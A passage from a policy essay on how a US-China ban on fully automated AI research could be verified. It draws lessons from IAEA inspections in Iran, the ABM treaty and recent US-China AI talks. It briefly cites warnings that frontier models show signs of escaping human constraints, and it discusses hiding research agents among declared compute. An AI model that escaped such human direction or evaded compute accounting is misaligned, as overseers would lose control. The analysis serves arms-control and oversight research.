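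Inspectors eventually gained far more access through negotiation. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, they could visit Natanz and Fordow daily. The final deal of July 2015 cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, limited enrichment to 3.67%, and put the workshops that made centrifuge parts under surveillance. Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. If Iran and the agency disagreed about access to an undeclared site, the deal gave them up to 24 days to settle it. That delay was tolerable for uranium, which leaves traces, but it would be a long delay when inspecting for fully automated AI research.

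People who followed the talks still disagree about why Iran agreed to negotiate. Officials in the Obama administration mostly credited sanctions, which more than halved Iran's oil exports between 2011 and 2013. Hassan Rouhani then won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get the sanctions eased. Trita Parsi, who wrote a history of the negotiations, instead credits an American concession. In secret talks in Oman in early 2013, American officials indicated that they could accept some enrichment in Iran, which the United States had long refused to do. According to a third account, Stuxnet and the assassinations gave sanctions time to work and helped dissuade Israel from bombing.

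Of the three possible causes of the inspections, sabotage has the least evidence behind it. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke and then installed thousands more, so by 2013 it had a larger program to bargain with than before the attack. The interim deal came more than three years after Stuxnet, but within months of the concession and while sanctions were doing the most damage. Sabotage may still have helped by delaying the program, since nobody can show that the talks would have come in time without it.

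There is better evidence that the threat of an open attack restrained a nuclear program. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line at the UN that analysts put at about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. Iran stayed below that amount until the interim deal by converting some of its stock into a form suited to reactor fuel. It had begun the conversion before his speech, so the threat may not have been the reason. If the threat did work, it relied on a quantity that inspectors were already measuring and publishing every three months. There is no comparable measure of how much of an AI laboratory's research is directed by people.

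President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment but continued to apply the Additional Protocol. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's best-known nuclear weapons scientist. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law, already under discussion, that required the government to stop applying the protocol unless sanctions were eased. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. According to the IAEA, inspectors have had no access since then to the workshops that make and test centrifuges.

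Two more acts of sabotage followed in 2021. After an explosion at Natanz in April, Iran raised its enrichment to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. After an attack on a workshop at Karaj in June, it removed the agency's cameras, said that saboteurs might have used them, and blocked replacements for about six months. American sanctions probably explain more of the lost access than sabotage does, because the new law explicitly demanded sanctions relief, but the attack at Karaj did lead Iran to treat the monitoring equipment as a threat.

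### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Before the strikes, inspectors still visited the most important plants, and the IAEA (2024) described Natanz and Fordow as under regular inspection. The dates below come mainly from the agency's June 2026 report and, for later months, from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

| Date | Event | Inspectors' access |
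|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement | Regular visits to declared enrichment plants |
| June 13–24, 2025 | Israel, joined by the United States on June 22, bombs nuclear sites | The agency stops work and decides to withdraw all inspectors |
| July 2, 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | None |
| September 9, 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on procedures for inspections | By November, visits to many undamaged sites but no bombed ones |
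| November 20, 2025 | The board demands an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement | No access to bombed sites |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The agency stops work again |
| June 2026 | Washington and Tehran sign a memorandum to end the war | One inspection, at the Bushehr power plant |
| September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the UN Security Council | Bushehr only |
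| November 13, 2026 | The agency asks Iran for "incremental steps" | No access beyond Bushehr |

Because of the strikes, the IAEA lost track of the uranium that worried it most. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% on June 13, 2025, and its inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of that. By June 2026, the agency could not say how much uranium of any grade Iran had, or where it was. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Instead, the agency bought commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan but not what they carried.

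The hardest case for the leverage argument is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA is still unsure exactly where the plant is and whether it holds nuclear material. Iran says the attacks hit the plant, but the agency cannot verify this.

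Iran withheld access to much more than the bombed sites. The agency counts 22 declared nuclear facilities and considers 13 of them undamaged by the June 2025 attacks. Inspectors visited many of these 13 in the autumn of 2025, but after the second round of attacks they got back only into Bushehr. The Jerusalem Post's description of the agency as "completely blind" since June 2025 is close to the truth for enriched uranium, but it overstates the overall loss, given the autumn visits.

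Iran and the Western powers disagree about why inspections have not resumed. In a letter of February 2026, Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable." In reply, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said they saw no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Both explanations have some truth. The attacks caused the inspectors' withdrawal in June 2025 and gave Iran a reason to fear revealing what had survived. But they don't explain why inspectors could not enter an undamaged laboratory in Tehran a year later, and Iran may just prefer to keep its options open.

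Iran was already cooperating poorly before the first strikes. The day before they began, the IAEA's board found it in breach for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran had responded to an earlier resolution, in November 2024, by announcing that it would quadruple its output of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials, but didn't say what they were. A government that expects to be bombed has a clear reason to move its most valuable equipment and materials away from sites that inspectors know about.

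Iran signed the memorandum of June 2026 after a second war and a naval blockade, so someone could cite it as evidence that leverage works. According to Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026), Iran agreed that its enriched stockpile would at minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. In return, the United States promised to lift the blockade, end sanctions on an agreed schedule and help arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction. Each side promised not to use or threaten force against the other. In *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one*, Hussain (2026) reports that analysts saw this as the familiar trade of nuclear limits for sanctions relief.

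The memorandum has so far brought talks but very little inspection. On June 22, American officials announced that Iran would invite inspectors back (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026), but an Iranian spokesman denied any new commitment the same day (PressTV, *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026). The 60 days allowed for a final deal ran out in August without one (The Jerusalem Post, *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*). In October, Vesti.az's *Иран назвал условие возвращения инспекторов на ядерные объекты* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Iran might reopen the bombed sites in exchange for sanctions relief. That account is third-hand, but it fits the memorandum. If it is right, the attacks let Iran bargain for sanctions relief with access it already owed under its safeguards agreement.

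The attacks also damaged the credibility of the promise not to attack. Israel began bombing on June 13, 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold another round of talks. On February 26, 2026, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, advised both sides at talks in Geneva, and the second war started two days later. An Iranian official weighing whether to admit inspectors would have little reason to think that talks or openness made an attack less likely.

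### An agreement to stay vulnerable

The United States and the Soviet Union managed the problem differently in May 1972, when they concluded the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each side to defend only two areas, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. This left most of both countries open to retaliation. A side with a good national defense might have hoped to strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in return, so limiting defenses made a first strike less attractive.

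The two governments checked compliance mainly with satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty calls "national technical means of verification." Article XII forbids each party to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things in ways that impede them, and the interim agreement contains the same rule. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled complaints in private. Soviet officials used it to object to the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

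The arrangement had limits. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. That six-year delay was acceptable only because one radar could not give the Soviet Union a working national missile defense.

This is better evidence that rivals can agree not to interfere with each other's monitoring than that they will open their laboratories to inspectors. Satellites could count missile silos, so neither superpower had to let inspectors in. Both left their cities vulnerable but kept enough missiles safe to retaliate, and neither threatened to destroy the other's weapons program unless it admitted inspectors. Under MAIM, by contrast, the AI projects themselves would have to stay easy to disable.

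The rule itself would transfer quite well to an AI agreement. The parties could promise from the first day not to blind satellites, tamper with power meters or hide data centers under industrial roofs. Keeping that promise would not require new technology or reveal how a laboratory trains its models.

### Few cases and different targets

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* found that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare. The evidence from Iraq and Iran covers only two countries, and the cases are not independent. Each Iranian episode shaped how Iran's leaders interpreted the next, and they could also study what had happened to Iraq.

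The cases are unrepresentative too. States tend to bomb a program when they already distrust its owner and think diplomacy is failing, so inspectors might have lost access anyway. The leverage argument is also mainly about threats, and bombings happen only after threats have failed, so these cases leave out any threat that worked. Iraq is one example of a threat that quickly led to access. In November 2002, with American forces gathering for an invasion, Saddam let UN inspectors return after a four-year absence. They found no revived nuclear program, but the United States invaded the following March. Other governments have presumably noticed that cooperating with inspectors did not save Saddam's government.

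In each bombing, stronger states attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States could hurt each other badly, so both have better reasons to avoid an attack. Either could also refuse inspectors more easily than Iran has. But a strong state might fear inspections less, since it could retaliate if its rival misused them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

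A strike on a data center would, if anything, set back inspections more than attacks on enrichment plants did. Inspectors can weigh uranium once they find it, and nobody can copy it. After a strike on a data center, they would have to recount the chips and could never establish how many copies of a model had left the building. If the owner of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents moved a tenth of them beforehand or salvaged a tenth from the wreckage, those chips would be enough to run the 10,000 AI researchers in the earlier example. The chip records that compute accounting depends on would have a gap where the parties were most suspicious. But a strike could still slow a rival considerably if it has to import its chips, because replacing the other 90,000 might take years.

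I would rely most on the finding that in none of these cases did an attack itself give inspectors better access. In Iran, access became much worse after the open attacks of 2025 and 2026. A government that wants to keep sabotage in reserve should therefore assume that using it would mean losing most of the information inspectors could have provided. An AI agreement could reduce that loss by settling beforehand what happens to inspections after an attack. It could give inspectors a right to stay at undamaged sites, give the owner a few days to report which chips survived, and require the attacker to refrain from further attacks while inspectors checked. Iran and the IAEA had to negotiate such procedures after the bombing, and their Cairo agreement lasted 72 days.

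## Whether the United States and China would accept it

Neither the United States nor China could use military force to make the other admit inspectors without risking nuclear war, so each would have to decide for itself that an agreement was better than the race. So far they have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit any research.

### What each side would give up

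The United States has the strongest models and far more chips than China. Under a ban on fully automated AI research, it would lose the chance to extend its lead from months to years, and China would lose the chance to overtake it through a discovery that American laboratories had missed.

A simple model, again with invented numbers, helps to show when each would still sign. Let winning the race be worth 100 to a country, losing it 0, and a loss of control over AI −100 to both. The ban would roughly preserve the present ranking, so let it be worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower. Then

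> value of racing = 100 × w × (1 − c) − 100 × c

where c is the chance that the race ends in a loss of control, and w is the country's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose w is 0.8 for the leader. If c is zero, racing is worth 80 to the leader, so it refuses the ban. It signs once c reaches about 11%. The follower, with a w of 0.2, signs whatever c is. If the race were even, the leader would sign at any c and the follower would hold out until c reached about 7%.

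The thresholds depend entirely on the invented values. But if the two countries care only about who wins, and the ban only divides the same prize differently, whatever one gains by signing, the other loses. Both can gain only if they share a danger, such as loss of control or a war that begins with sabotage of a data center. If that danger is large enough, the country that gains more from the ban can compensate the other, for instance with trade or chips.

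American officials mostly talk as if w were high and c were low, and a government that believes this has little reason to sign. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

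The United States might change its mind after a serious accident in an American laboratory, or if it doubted that it could keep its discoveries to itself. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. If the memo is right, China would get some of the results of automated AI research in the United States, and a longer American lead would be worth less than it seems. The same accusations would also make Washington more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

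### Fewer chips, equal inspections

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he has an interest in making American export controls look effective.

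This gap gives China a reason to want the ban. While people direct research, a country with many good engineers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Once AI systems direct it, chips are needed to run the researchers as well as the experiments. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. The American site would advance nearly four times as fast if both sites ran only research agents and progress grew with the square root of research labor, as in the earlier illustration of a tenfold speedup.

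The specimen clause would shift the advantage from chips back toward people. It allows agents 20,000 H100-hours between human decisions, so agents running on a million H100-equivalents would need 50 human decisions an hour, day and night. A country with ten times as many chips would need ten times as many competent directors to use them all this way.

China is short of computing capacity but could still pose a danger by starting fully automated AI research. Going by Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, 10,000 automated researchers would use only about 0.5% of the capacity China had at the end of 2025. China would probably struggle to keep up with a larger American effort, however.

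Chinese leaders might still see the ban as a way to keep their country in second place, especially if the United States kept restricting its chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier model. Three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centers. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect these curbs to test the two countries' détente. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely.

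American officials could conclude that export controls already slow China enough to make a treaty unnecessary. That would be reasonable if they feared only Chinese dominance, but export controls do not stop an American laboratory from losing control of its own systems.

The United States could also offer to sell China better chips in return for signing, on condition that the chips stayed in declared data centers. Inspectors would then have a sales record for each of these chips. China would gain computing power for commercial services and human-directed research. It would also have more capacity to cheat later, so the offer would be safer once chips had licenses that expire.

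Unequal chip stocks also make it hard to define equal inspection rights. Suppose one country has ten million H100-equivalents at 100 sites and the other has one million at ten. If each must accept 20 visits a year, inspectors reach every site in the smaller country twice a year but each site in the larger one only once in five years. If every site gets two visits a year, the larger country hosts 200 visits and the smaller one 20. The larger country probably also has better research, so it would reveal more at each visit.

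Compute accounting has the same problem. If 1% of each country's chips were unexplained, the larger country would have 100,000 unexplained chips, enough for ten recursions of 10,000 agents each, while the smaller would have enough for only one. An equal limit on the number of unexplained chips would be fairer than an equal percentage, but to stay within a limit of 10,000, the larger country would have to account for 99.9% of its stock. If that were the United States, it would need ten times the accuracy.

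The two governments also have different worries. China's main concern would be the enormous declared sites in the United States, where 10,000 agents doing AI research could be hidden among those serving ordinary customers. The United States would worry more about undeclared sites in China that use smuggled chips. China would therefore probably value thorough audits of declared data centers most, while the United States would value short-notice inspections of suspicious buildings. This difference may help negotiators, because each side could grant the kind of access that the other wants more.

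### The companies in between

American companies hold most of the evidence inspectors would need in the United States, and several of them plan to automate their research. A president could sign a treaty without their consent, but inspectors would learn much less if the companies contested every request.

The US government can make a laboratory act quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts. The order is an encouraging precedent for enforcing a treaty at home. But it would also have barred a Chinese inspector from using either model, so Washington would have to write exceptions for inspectors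 into its security rules.

The commercial stakes are large. On November 18, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks, announced a statement against Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. Signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, several Nobel laureates, and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face. The institute accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while advertising it to investors as a "competitive advantage." It cites Anthropic's stock-market filing for the claims that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code and that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI.

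The charge of inconsistency has some force. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all." Anthropic argues that stopping alone would achieve much less than stopping together. That argument would be more convincing if the company worked hard for a binding agreement, as Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, asks it to. Aguirre's claim that "most experts" expect people to lose control of self-improving AI goes further than the interviews with AI researchers, who were divided.

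A company's filing to investors could be useful to a foreign government. American law penalizes false statements to investors, so the company has a reason to report truthfully how much of its research it has automated, although it has no reason to use a treaty's definitions when it does.

Many people suspect that calls for a pause mainly serve the companies already ahead. The Fudan University analysis notes that Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on June 1, 2026, a week after raising money at a $965 billion valuation, and published its conditional offer to pause three days after filing. Anthropic released two new models on June 9. The analysis also reports similar suspicions from Americans. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks Anthropic wants restrictive rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Sam Altman of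 OpenAI has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing."

These suspicions apply more to a general pause than to a ban on automated research. A general pause would keep companies in their current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. The narrower ban would let laggards catch up through research that people direct, and it would most restrict the company closest to automating its research, which, according to Anthropic's own filing, could well be Anthropic. The ban might still favor big companies, because they could more easily afford the record-keeping and audits. Negotiators could reduce this effect by agreeing to less frequent inspections for small companies.

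The Fudan analysis also quotes skeptics who think Anthropic has exaggerated how close the technology is. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of such claims, considers faster programming under human supervision fundamentally different from autonomous self-improvement. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, doubts that current language models can improve themselves autonomously. If they are right, companies would give up almost nothing under a ban for now, and engineers would have more time to build the verification system.

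The companies' work for the American military makes the Chinese suspicion harder to answer. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. The Fudan analysis infers that leading research is moving out of sight, which goes somewhat further than the evidence, since a finished model can be used on a classified network without any research being done there. The analysis also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) presumes that the targets of those operations include China. A Chinese official could reasonably notice that the company offering a verified pause also helps an agency that might carry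 out the sabotage.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical promises that the two governments published afterward, to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. The Chinese account added that AI must remain under human control. Lonergan classes the dialogue and reporting channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. She notes that they would not restrain either country's AI development and come with no verification or enforcement. They therefore do not limit automated research or provide a way to verify such a limit.

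The United States and China use different terms for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," but China's English text still says "AI." Because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, a treaty banning work toward superintelligence could mean something very different in Washington than at the Center for AI Safety.

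Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The public statements also leave unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

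When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump spoke against global regulation that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The official Chinese account (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) does not mention this agreement. It records only a general appeal by Xi to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement covers military decisions, so it would not restrict a laboratory's research agents, and nobody has described a way to check it.

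The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, covers only American laboratories. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these steps limits automated research or gives China anything to check. The auditors could still help with a later treaty if they learned to examine who directs a company's research.

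The widest international statement, the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), comes closest to verification. It had 22 signatures when it appeared on September 21, including those of the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China was among the signatories. The call remained open, and three days later the civil society groups behind the *Statement on RSI 2026* counted more than 27 heads of state and government among its signatories.

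The text says that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control," which is close to the test in the specimen clause, but it doesn't apply that principle specifically to research or set any limit on automated research. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. It doesn't supply a means of verification, and crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a halt.

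The signatures still matter for enforcement. The Dutch prime minister signed, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The original 22 signatories did not include the leaders of South Korea or Taiwan, whose companies make most of the advanced memory and chips that a coalition would have to withhold from a country that refused to join.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest statement on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*. In the model's terms, the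 essay is some evidence that c is no longer zero in Beijing. But it does not commit the Chinese government to limiting research or accepting inspections.

Neither the leaders' joint call nor the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting endorses or rejects attacks on AI projects. The military agreement that Bessent described would not forbid them, because a person could order a strike on a data center without violating it.

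### Skeptical and hopeful readings

Skeptics in both countries can find support in this record. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the trade and investment bodies that came out of the leaders' May summit as "a management device" that appeared to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. The Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's offer is more pessimistic about any pause. It argues that no state wants to restrict its own capabilities, that nobody has workable verification standards, and that models would change several times while diplomats negotiated. It also objects that a deal would not cover thousands of startups and open-source developers. That objection is weaker against a ban with a size threshold, because most of those developers could not afford to run 10,000 agents.

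Other assessments are more hopeful. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" because the two governments had begun to treat the subject more pragmatically. Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" after the September talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either."

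Both governments have repeatedly endorsed human control, which is probably the best reason for hope. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, they have now extended the principle to other major military actions. Applying it to the design of new AI systems would be a natural next step. It would also be harder, because both governments may expect to gain a great deal from automated research, while they expected to gain little from letting machines launch their missiles.

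The United States and China could start by deciding what counts as an incident. They could require each government to notify the other through the new channel if a laboratory in its country found that its agents had been designing a successor without human direction. Neither side could verify that the other was reporting honestly, but they would at least have to discuss what human direction means. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their main unresolved issue is tariffs.
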